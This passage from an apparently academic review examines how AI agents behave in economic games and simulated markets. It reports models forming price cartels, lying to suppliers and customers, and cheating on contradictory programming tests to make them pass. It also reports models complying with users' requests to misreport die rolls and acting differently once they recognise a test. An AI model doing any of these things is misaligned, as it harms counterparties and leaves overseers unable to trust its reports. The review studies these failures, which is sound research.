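Other work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence on how well the effects of such training generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended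 behaviour they had been trained on first.

Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, because developers can often train against a failure they know to look for and then check the result, but a character is supposed to guide the model in situations that nobody thought to check.

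### A year in the vending business

A simulated vending business shows how training for one purpose can affect conduct the developer wasn't trying to change. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from a vending machine over a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

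In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson attributes the bad behaviour to Anthropic's training of Claude in business and in resisting hostile agents, and reports that the behaviour "disappeared" when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 supports a more cautious version of this claim. It describes that training as only a contributing cause of "misaligned behavior including dishonesty" in Opus 4.7. The passage concerns Vending-Bench 2, where agents don't compete, and doesn't mention cartels or refunds. Opus 4.8 may have differed from its predecessor in other relevant ways. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 but found some price-fixing, though less than before. In one run, the model considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, then went ahead and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%.

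When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, it seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. If the written reasoning is accurate, removing the training restored some of the good conduct but not the ethical motive for it.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It paid fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. An agent can be honest without losing this much money, since GPT-5.5 refunded its customers, quoted real prices to suppliers and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve Claude's business skills and keep its conduct ethical.

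Some of the old behaviour returned less than two weeks later. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and was the only model in five Arena runs to propose fixing prices. In separate simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. It once called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

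In July, Miranda (2026) reported in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* that Claude Opus 5 formed cartels, lied to suppliers and betrayed rivals. By September, Andon Labs had reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 5.5 did not collude but did show suppliers fake price histories.

| Model | Fixed prices with competitors | Deceived suppliers or customers |
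|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | No instances found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | No | Yes |

Some of this variation may arise because the models faced different rivals, and a cartel needs a willing partner. In the Opus 5 test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it (*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, Vending Times, 2026). Several models also knew that they were in a simulation, which gave them an excuse for their conduct. The newest, Claude Fable 5.2, remembered the paper describing the test and suspected that suppliers and complaining customers were traps, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). The table is therefore a poor guide to how these models would run a real business, but it shows how little one version's conduct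 predicts the next one's.

### Upbringing that can be revised

Li and Shirado compare the training that makes models cooperative with the way small children learn norms. In both cases, someone else's approval shapes the learner's habits before the learner can judge those habits. Parents who want to raise a child to be honest but not gullible face a problem similar to Anthropic's.

Unlike parents, developers can remove one lesson and train again. Anthropic identified training that had encouraged dishonesty and left it out of the next model, whereas no society could correct the upbringing of a generation of dishonest traders that quickly. Being able to correct training this way is an advantage for an institution that has to deal with badly behaved agents.

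It also means that a model's good conduct lasts only as long as the developer chooses to train for it, and the developer may have commercial reasons not to. Children learn from parents, teachers and friends who want different things from them, so one person's mistake rarely harms a whole generation. But all copies of a model share the same training, so a mistake in it reaches every company that uses the model on the same day.

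The people and agents on the other side of a deal may not notice the change. A supplier that had learned to distrust a purchasing agent running on Opus 4.7 would have been too suspicious once the buyer switched to Opus 4.8. If the supplier then relaxed and the buyer moved to Fable 5 in June, the supplier would have been too trusting.

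## How prompts, personas and operators set an agent's social preferences

An operator can change how its agent treats others by editing the system prompt, without waiting for a new model. Suppose a hospital deploys a purchasing agent. Someone might rewrite its price list in cents instead of dollars, which changes only the wording. The prompt might also give the agent a persona ("You are a shrewd negotiator"), an explicit instruction ("Concede nothing to suppliers unless you have to"), or a goal, such as cutting spending by 15%, that makes ruthlessness useful without mentioning it. Researchers have tested all of these influences, though many experiments mix them.

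### Philanthropists and shrewd businesspeople

Phelps and Russell (2023) ran an early large test in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*. They wrote 15 role prompts for GPT-3.5, three each for altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and control groups. The roles included a "selfless philanthropist" (altruistic) and a "shrewd businessperson" (selfish). GPT-3.5 then played the dictator game and six-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners.

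The roles had the larger effect in the dictator game. On a scale of generosity from 0 to 1, altruistic roles averaged 0.44, control roles 0.18 and selfish roles 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma, altruistic roles cooperated 67% of the time, control roles 56%, selfish roles 41% and competitive roles 34%. The prompt for that game instructed every agent to stay in its role but also described the object as earning as much money as possible, so agents with altruistic roles had conflicting instructions.

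Phelps and Russell also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters and the names and order of the options. In their statistical model, an agent one standard deviation more cooperative than its group's average had about 2.7 times the average agent's odds of cooperating. By comparison, a selfish role roughly halved the odds in one version of GPT-3.5 facing a partner that opened by defecting. Incidental wording may have mattered about as much as the roles did, although the variation within groups also includes differences between the three role descriptions.

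### The same game in different units

Models newer than GPT-3.5 are also sensitive to wording. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. They presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which each player tried to minimise its penalties. If both players chose Option B (cooperation), each received a penalty of 2, and if both chose Option A, each received 6. If they chose differently, the one who chose A received no penalty and the other received 10.

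The researchers multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, as long as players care only about the penalties. They also gave each agent a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and ran the game in five languages. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

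| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales (%) | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, other eight scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68 | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87 | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49 | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91 | −44 | −30 |

Grok's cooperation rate more than tripled between its lowest and highest scales. At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told that they were selfish.

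Han and colleagues do not identify the cause of this reversal, but a misreading of the payoffs could produce it. If a model treats the penalties as points to collect, option B earns 10 instead of 6 when the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 when the other player chooses B. A selfish player would therefore choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation. A cooperative player would choose A, because the players collect 6 each if both choose A but only 2 each if both choose B. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake more likely by telling models to maximise a reward, although Qwen's reversal is too large to come from those two languages alone.

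If this explanation is right, the personas worked but the models misinterpreted the game, so an operator would still get the opposite of what it asked for. Most of these models are small and cheap, and larger ones may interpret payoffs more reliably.

### Personas and explicit instructions

More detailed characters don't always influence an agent more. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), four small open models took on one of 20 characters per session and played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. The characters included Miguel, who refuses to exploit anyone, and Pedro, who is charming but cares about profit. Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Microsoft's phi4 and the small Ministral model split every time in most sessions, whichever character they played, while two Gemma models varied more.

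Characters that Leon and colleagues classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, and "analytical" ones were more likely to exploit their partner. These results are less reliable than the difference between models, because the analytical group had only two characters and each character played only eight sessions across all the models and settings.

A plain instruction to be selfish tends to have a stronger effect. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard to play trust games as selfish players, as unselfish players or without any such request. The request affected the results more than the model or the version of the game did. Models asked to be selfish sent and returned less money than people did, but still sent and returned some. Each model played both sides of the game, often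 30 times in a single answer, so it may have kept the two players' choices consistent.

Yadav and colleagues found a similar limit in bargaining. Agents told to be greedy or selfless almost always picked a matching strategy, but their outcomes were less extreme than the researchers expected. Training for helpfulness may make their offers more moderate.

Prompts may lower a model's generosity more easily than they raise it. In Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, the word "selfish" lowered giving far more than "generous" raised it. However, the model already gave almost half without a persona, so its giving had little room to increase.

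Operators can also set traits with numerical scores. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a language model profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". They compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by people in ten roles from classic games. They could closely match the distribution of people's choices by varying only risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Profiles fitted to a person's choices in some games also predicted that person's choices in another game.

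Jackson and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't mean the model has captured people's motives. But their results make it hard to attribute one set of social preferences to a model that can imitate a trusting player in one conversation and a suspicious one in the next. An institution would be dealing with whichever profile the operator had chosen.

### Goals that make cheating useful

An operator may not need to mention selfishness to get selfish behavior. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a contradictory test, so they could make the tests pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Only 27% of these attempts ended with a clear explanation of the conflict to the user.

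Although the goal gave models a reason to cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradictory test in 238. This is evidence about honesty towards the user, but a model that won't deceive its user might still deceive others on the user's behalf.

### Asking an agent to cheat for you

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied that second kind of dishonesty, and the people who ask for it, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

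In the first study, 597 people either reported the die rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program. Some of those who delegated had to write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". Others chose which of three sets of past reports the program would learn from: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

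| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty (%) |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95 |
| A program following the participant's rules | about 75 |
| A program trained on data the participant chose | about 50 |
| A program given a goal on a dial | about 15 |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid lying partly so that they don't have to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing themselves that way, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can have the program misreport the roll without explicitly telling it to.

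The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. A participant who set the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so this definition of honesty can't explain the whole effect.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of their instructions were requests for some cheating, and they requested no more cheating from machines than from people. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that human agents complied with 42% of requests to cheat fully, compared with 93% for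 GPT-4. The human agents refused most of these requests even though they earned a bonus for following them.

A follow-up tested four models on 55 of the requests that people had written for machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The 42% for people comes from a different set of requests, so it is fairer to compare it with the 93% than with these rates.

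In a version where people reported earnings and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross, human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. The models may have been more cautious in this version because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. On average, people intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% compared with 85.0%).

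Warnings reduced cheating in the die-roll task, but general ones worked poorly. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the researchers added a ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message. A company that runs a tax-filing service could add such a ban automatically, but a dishonest operator running its own model would leave it out.

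All four models are now old. The newer Claude models had a perfect record in the programming test, but that doesn't show whether they would refuse these requests, because cheating in that test would have misled the user, while here the user wanted it.

### Can an institution rely on something the operator can switch off?

These experiments support the pessimistic argument that an institution can rely only on the operator's disposition, not on the agent's. Institutions need good dispositions most where nobody is checking, but an operator can remove an agent's disposition with a line of text that nobody else sees, and will often gain by doing so.

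People also put aside their usual generosity in some roles. A defence lawyer doesn't look for the fairest outcome for both sides, and a bond trader doesn't offer a discount to a buyer who seems tired. Courts and markets can still work because the other side has its own advocate or can trade elsewhere. They also set limits that a client's wishes don't remove, so a lawyer who is allowed to argue for a guilty client still isn't allowed to forge a receipt for him.

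An institution can tolerate selfish agents in many roles, as long as they refuse dishonest instructions, such as forging a receipt. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people often refused such instructions, but the models usually complied. The case for requiring honesty from those models is therefore stronger than the comparison with lawyers suggests.

Operators cannot always remove a disposition at will. Two of the models in the split-or-steal game mostly ignored the characters they were assigned, and the prompt "You are selfish" sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. But this gives institutions little protection, because an operator can try different prompts until one works. Limits that developers train into a model are more promising. If a model refuses to lie whatever its operator writes, other parties can rely on its honesty without trusting the operator, at least until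 the developer releases a new version.

Operators may also have reasons to leave an agent's good dispositions alone. A hospital that cheats its suppliers can lose them, and it is still responsible for what its agent does. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm that unlawfully fixed prices and a tool that was sanctioned for writing false reviews. But reputation and law restrain operators only when someone can trace the harm, and an operator that gives its agent a vague goal can claim it never asked for the misconduct. Courts could remove that excuse by holding operators responsible for results, regardless of how they worded the prompt.

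The argument therefore holds for generosity and for taking care over work that nobody checks, such as peer review. It is weaker for honesty, because training might stop operators from weakening it, and for conduct that other people can trace to an operator with something to lose.

### Exploiting a cooperative agent

An operator may make its agent tougher for defensive reasons, because people may take advantage of a cooperative one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people and were keen to exploit the agents. Some seem to have thought this acceptable. People who feel little guilt about taking advantage of a program may forget that it is spending somebody's money.

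The simplest way to exploit an altruistic agent is to keep defecting. When given altruistic roles, the last version of GPT-3.5 that Phelps and Russell tested cooperated at least 75% of the time, even with a partner that always defected. In their game, each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected, while a lone defector earned $7 and the cooperator nothing. Over six rounds against an agent that cooperates 75% of the time, a constant defector earns an average of $36 and the agent earns $4.50. Each would have earned $30 if both had cooperated throughout. Against a tit-for-tat agent, which retaliates after each defection, a constant defector earns only $22, or $8 less than it would by cooperating.

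A more patient partner can cooperate first and cheat when retaliation is no longer possible. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models often mentioned "trust" and "reputation" in their reasoning through round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten, the last round. This change is consistent with a plan to build trust and then exploit it, though the models may not have considered defecting until the last round.

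Appeals to sympathy are harder to assess. In Leon and colleagues' game, talk of friendship was associated with splitting, and talk of money or vengeance with stealing. But players who already meant to split may have talked more about friendship. A stronger test would have a partner plead hardship in some games and say nothing in others, while keeping the payoffs and the partner's later moves the same.

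False claims of need could be especially effective against an agent that dislikes being ahead. Suppose a deal earns a hospital and its supplier $10 each, but the supplier says it will make only $2. If the hospital's agent had GPT-4o's estimated β of 0.61, it would prefer to hand over $4 so that each side appears to end up with $6, when the supplier would actually have $14. If the agent does this for anyone who asks, honest suppliers have a reason to exaggerate too. The agent could ask for evidence before making a concession, but checking costs money, and a supplier in real trouble may not have the paperwork ready.

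### A race to be slightly less generous

Operators can end up with a market of stingy agents even if they would all prefer a market of generous ones. For example, ten companies might have agents that trade with one another. Each agent spends some money on favours, such as rearranging a delivery to suit a partner, and each dollar spent is worth $2 in total to the other companies. Every company earns $100 before favours. If each agent spends $20, each company ends up with $100 − $20 + $40 = $120.

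Now one operator edits its prompt so that its agent spends only $18. That operator's company earns $122, and the other nine earn about $119.56 each. A manager comparing the results would see that the less generous agent did better. If the other nine make the same edit, everyone earns $118, which is less than they earned before the edits. Each operator can then gain another $2 by cutting to $16. If they all keep cutting, the favours disappear and every company earns $100.

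No operator in this example wants to cheat anyone, and none makes its agent selfish in one step. Customers may add to the pressure. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

The race stops if partners respond strongly enough. An operator that spends $1 less on favours saves $1, but if the others together spend 50 cents less on favours for it, it loses favours worth $1 and gains nothing. Any stronger response leaves it worse off. However, partners have to notice the cut first, and $2 less in favours over a quarter could easily look like ordinary bad luck. Operators can also avoid the race by bargaining harder over price while leaving favours alone. In Affonso's comparison, models that cooperated more in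 the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less in bargaining games, so a company may not have to give up a cooperative agent to get a tough negotiator.

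## Whether classic economic games measure a model's dispositions

A company that picks a purchasing agent because its model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the agent will treat suppliers the way it treated the other player. There are three reasons to doubt this. The model's training data may have included the game and its usual results (contamination). The model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour to suit the test. Even if neither happens, the game may lack external validity, meaning that behaviour in a game played for points may not predict behaviour at work.

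Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a newly invented game can't be in the training data, but a paragraph describing its rules and payoffs still looks like an experiment.

### What models remember about the games

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compares two games that measure how many steps ahead a player thinks, one famous and one less so. In the famous one, the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the other, the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People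 most often choose 17.

The researchers asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for each game. The models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game. They also showed deeper reasoning in the beauty contest. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in that game, but in the 11–20 game GPT-4 and most of the other models mostly chose 19 or 20, which takes at most one step of strategic reasoning.

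This fits the idea that models do well at games described in their training data. But some models also misread the rules of the 11–20 game as giving the bonus to whoever asked for one shekel more. Claude 3 Opus explained its high requests as a way to be fair to the other player. Either misreading the rules or trying to be fair would make a model look like a shallow reasoner, even if memorization had no effect.

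Researchers have several ways to reduce the influence of memory:

| Remedy | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | Affonso's randomised letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect" | The payoffs still identify the game |
| A disguised story | The same payoffs in a tale about two shops | The story may bring norms of its own |
| Changed payoffs | Rejecting an offer now earns the responder money | The model may misread the change or have other motives |
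| A newly invented game | A variant that nobody has published | The model may still recognise a test |

### When the usual answer stops paying

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game for 12 small open models. A responder that rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder maximizing its points should have rejected anything below 40. People in the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Offers of 33 and 37 out of 100 can therefore distinguish a model that follows the new payoffs, which would reject them, from one that copies the usual human pattern, which would tend to accept them. Models playing the proposer rarely made such offers, so Bin Tareaf gave each responder a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50.

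Models could get 40 by refusing an offer, but only one switched from rejecting to accepting at that threshold. This was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the only model trained to reason. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models moved part of the way towards the threshold, and two moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10.

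Qwen3-32B showed no threshold in the ordinary game. In the changed game, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a memorised human boundary. Mild altruism would also explain these choices. If a rejection still leaves the proposer with nothing, accepting 33 leaves the responder with 7 points fewer than rejecting and the proposer with 67 more, while accepting 30 leaves the responder with 10 fewer and the proposer with 70 more. A responder who valued the proposer's points at about an eighth of its own would accept 33 and reject 30. It would also accept every offer in the ordinary game, so it would show no threshold there.

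A modified prisoner's dilemma gives a clearer sign of memorization. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Neither greed nor kindness explains these defections, but a model that had learned that players defect at the end might defect this way.

The layout of a prompt can also make a model seem to recall a published experiment. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten. With several models, the agents agreed from the first interaction. They had all seen the names in the same order and were choosing the first one. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of these models took 75 to 129 interactions to settle on a name, up from 50, the fewest the test could detect. All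 five still settled on the same name, so they shared some preference among the names, but part of the instant agreement had come from the shared order of the list.

### Forty descriptions of one game

If a game measures a disposition, a model should play it in much the same way however the researcher describes it. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven tasks, keeping the payoffs the same. They fitted a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the stakes under some of the descriptions, then applied it to a description they had left out and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that description. A score of 0 means that the two formulas predict equally well by any standard, and higher scores mean that the first formula carries over less well to the new description.

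Results depended most on the description in the games that are supposed to measure social dispositions. The average score was 0.46 for the public goods game, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for both the dictator and trust games. It was about 0.20 for the beauty contest and for simple games with a payoff table, and 0.05 for choices between lotteries.

This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a model with one prompt, though the scores may make it look worse than it is. The measure doesn't account for the size of a difference, so a small but consistent change in gifts can score as high as a large one. There was also no human comparison, and people might well divide money differently if one story described it as a windfall and another as wages.

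Asking models to reason step by step lowered the overall average from 0.37 to 0.33 but raised the score for the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1 did better than most, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on the three tasks that don't involve sharing.

A model's sensitivity to changes that carry no information is harder to justify. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Only eight of 71 comparisons of this kind showed a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as a selfish persona. But a researcher who runs a single version can't tell whether a change that carries no information would alter the result. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers also routinely report how results change with the scale of the payoffs.

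### Retrieving a type of play

Teo makes the most detailed case that models retrieve a type of play instead of computing a response to the particular game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 in 360 combinations of model size (six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), randomness, numerical precision, training and wording. In each combination, 24 groups of four played the ten-round public goods game, and Teo compared their play with that of 96 people who had played it in St. Gallen.

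The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The few combinations in which contributions fell all used the three-billion-parameter model with a competitive prompt. Models with post-training contributed more at the start than models with pretraining alone, so some of that generosity probably came from post-training.

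Only the largest model responded to the length of the game. After post-training, it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings.

Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size, and three of the six models punished high contributors more heavily. Two of those three, the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, did so even in the first round, before any player had a reason for revenge. These results are rough, partly because the program counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

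Teo concludes that these models are "static" players, meaning that a model identifies the category of game, such as a repeated game with no fixed end, retrieves a level of cooperation that fits the category and then sticks to it. The beauty contest results also suggest this. The largest model guessed 44.44 (two thirds of two thirds of 100) at every randomness setting, whereas people's guesses varied widely around an average of 36.7.

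Flat contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Teo also asked the models how much they would give if the others gave various amounts. The largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, close to the figure for people who cooperate conditionally. Suppose an agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average. If four such agents start at 10 tokens, they will give 10 in every round, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, even though each is responding to the others. Contributions fall in human groups partly because people differ and some give less than their partners. In a group of copies, there may be no such differences to start the decline. Adding a scripted free-rider to the group would better test whether the others adjust.

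The models were also told to answer with only a number, which left them little room to work out an answer in writing. And Teo's paper is a working draft about one older family of models. As Teo acknowledges, it describes their behaviour and can't establish what they compute internally. Larger models do respond to the last round, as when Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in round ten of Affonso's games. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear in models larger than those tested. But larger models could also be recalling last-round defection from a textbook, as Qwen3-32B may have done when defecting was no longer advantageous.

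Even if models choose their moves in these games from memory, they could still have a social disposition. We call people considerate even when they hold a door open for a stranger out of habit. Whether a model's play reflects a disposition depends on what it has stored. A habit of dealing fairly with people should carry over to dealings with suppliers, but a memory of how students play the ultimatum game might not.

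### Noticing the test

Bin Tareaf asked the models, outside the games, whether they could name each game. Their answers did not predict how they played. This is some reassurance that the models, at least small ones, weren't playing from memory, but a model could notice that it is in an experiment without knowing the game's name.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a finding that models gave more in the dictator and ultimatum games when told that a third party would observe them. Models also seem to respond to hints about what the researcher wants. When Gao and colleagues included three sample answers in the prompt for the 11–20 game, the models' answers clustered around the samples, whether the samples were high, such as 19, or low, such as 12. Gao and colleagues compare this to the "demand effect", in which participants give the answer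 they think the experimenter wants.

A model that takes a game for a mathematics problem might defect, so we can't correct for recognition by assuming that models always behave better in tests. The problem is worse with newer models, which are better at recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. Hiding the payoffs in an ordinary task helps only if the task is convincing.

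### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers hope to replace human participants with models, which would be cheaper and faster. If models could stand in for people, that would suggest they had learned a good deal about how people treat one another. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that models broadly reproduce human tendencies in several games, but are more cooperative and altruistic than the median person.

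Averages can hide large failures to match human behavior, though. The human cooperation rate of about 37% is near the middle of the range for Affonso's 25 models, so a pool of models could match people on average even if hardly any of them did individually. Bin Tareaf found that eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round of the public goods game, but none did in the last. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, none of the 12 models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%.

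Researchers can sometimes get a model to match human behavior by changing the prompt. In Cross and colleagues' experiment, people trusted a partner more after seeing the partner punish selfishness. GPT-4o agents didn't until the researchers asked them to consider what kind of person their partner was, after which they sent punishers 22% more. That prompt is reasonable, but the more prompts researchers try before they find a match, the weaker the match is as evidence of the model's own tendencies. Gao and colleagues tried personas, different languages, worked examples and giving models the original paper on the 11–20 game. The only model whose answers they couldn't statistically distinguish from people's was a version of GPT-4o they had trained on the human answers.

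Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, warn that a prompt can match human choices in one game and fail in another. Telling a model to offer between $6 and $9 at random could reproduce human gifts in a $20 dictator game but would be useless in a $5 one. They instead wrote prompts based on a theory of how people reason, fitted the mix of prompts to human choices in the 11–20 game, and tested it on variants. They then generated 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, their GPT-4o agents gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as ordinary GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as a standard equilibrium prediction.

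The researchers built these agents months before the games existed, so the agents can't have relied on remembered results. This is good evidence that a model's knowledge of people extends beyond famous experiments. But the agents needed instructions about how to reason, and the theory behind those instructions is about how far ahead people think rather than how kind they are.

### How well the games predict what people do

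Economists have had similar doubts about human players. In 2007 Levitt and List described six differences between laboratory games and life, including scrutiny by the experimenter, a lack of anonymity, unusual stakes and artificial limits on what players can do. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested how much such differences matter. In London, 363 volunteers played seven games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On another day, as each volunteer left the laboratory, an assistant asked for help with some boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a charity or the laboratory.

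Choices in the games predicted almost nothing about behaviour outside them. Only one of 48 correlations between the two was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, which summarises the published version, reports one in 40, and none after correcting for the number of comparisons. The published version also reviewed other studies and found that about a third of their correlations were significant.

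The experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Some comparisons had only half as many people. In the boxes situation, 88% of people helped, which left little variation for the games to explain. A single request is also a noisy measure of how helpful somebody is. Rustagi's game with Ethiopian herders predicted behaviour better, at least for groups with a grazing ban. That game resembled the herders' real problem, and the trees reflected years of behaviour.

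So it would be unfair to dismiss a model's results because games predict its conduct imperfectly. Games might even predict conduct better for models than for people in one respect, because a company can test exactly the model it will deploy, with the same system prompt, whereas students in a laboratory differ from the managers who sign contracts. In other respects games may predict worse for models, because a model has nothing of its own at stake and may have read the answer in its training data.

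### What the games can still show

Games are most informative when researchers change one thing and see whether the model's behavior changes. A single fair offer could come from memory, kindness or caution. But if a model cooperates with reliable partners and stops cooperating with cheats, even under new labels and payoffs, memory becomes a poor explanation. Some failures are also easier to interpret than successes. Qwen3-14B's drop of 58 points after its options swapped places is strong evidence that its cooperation in that game wasn't stable, whatever text it was trained on.

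Games are cheap enough to repeat with every new version of a model and can help researchers decide what to study more carefully. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a "simulate-then-validate" approach, in which researchers use models to choose which hypotheses to test on people. A company could similarly use games to choose which behaviours to examine in realistic tasks, which cost more to build but resemble the agent's job.

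For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its purchasing agent reciprocates could first test it on the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, then shuffle the labels and change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is no longer the best one. It could then present the same incentives as two months of orders from a supplier whose deliveries are sometimes late. If the agent rewards reliability only in the ordinary game, its behavior probably reflects familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma rather than a general disposition to reciprocate.

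## How agents treat one another in working environments

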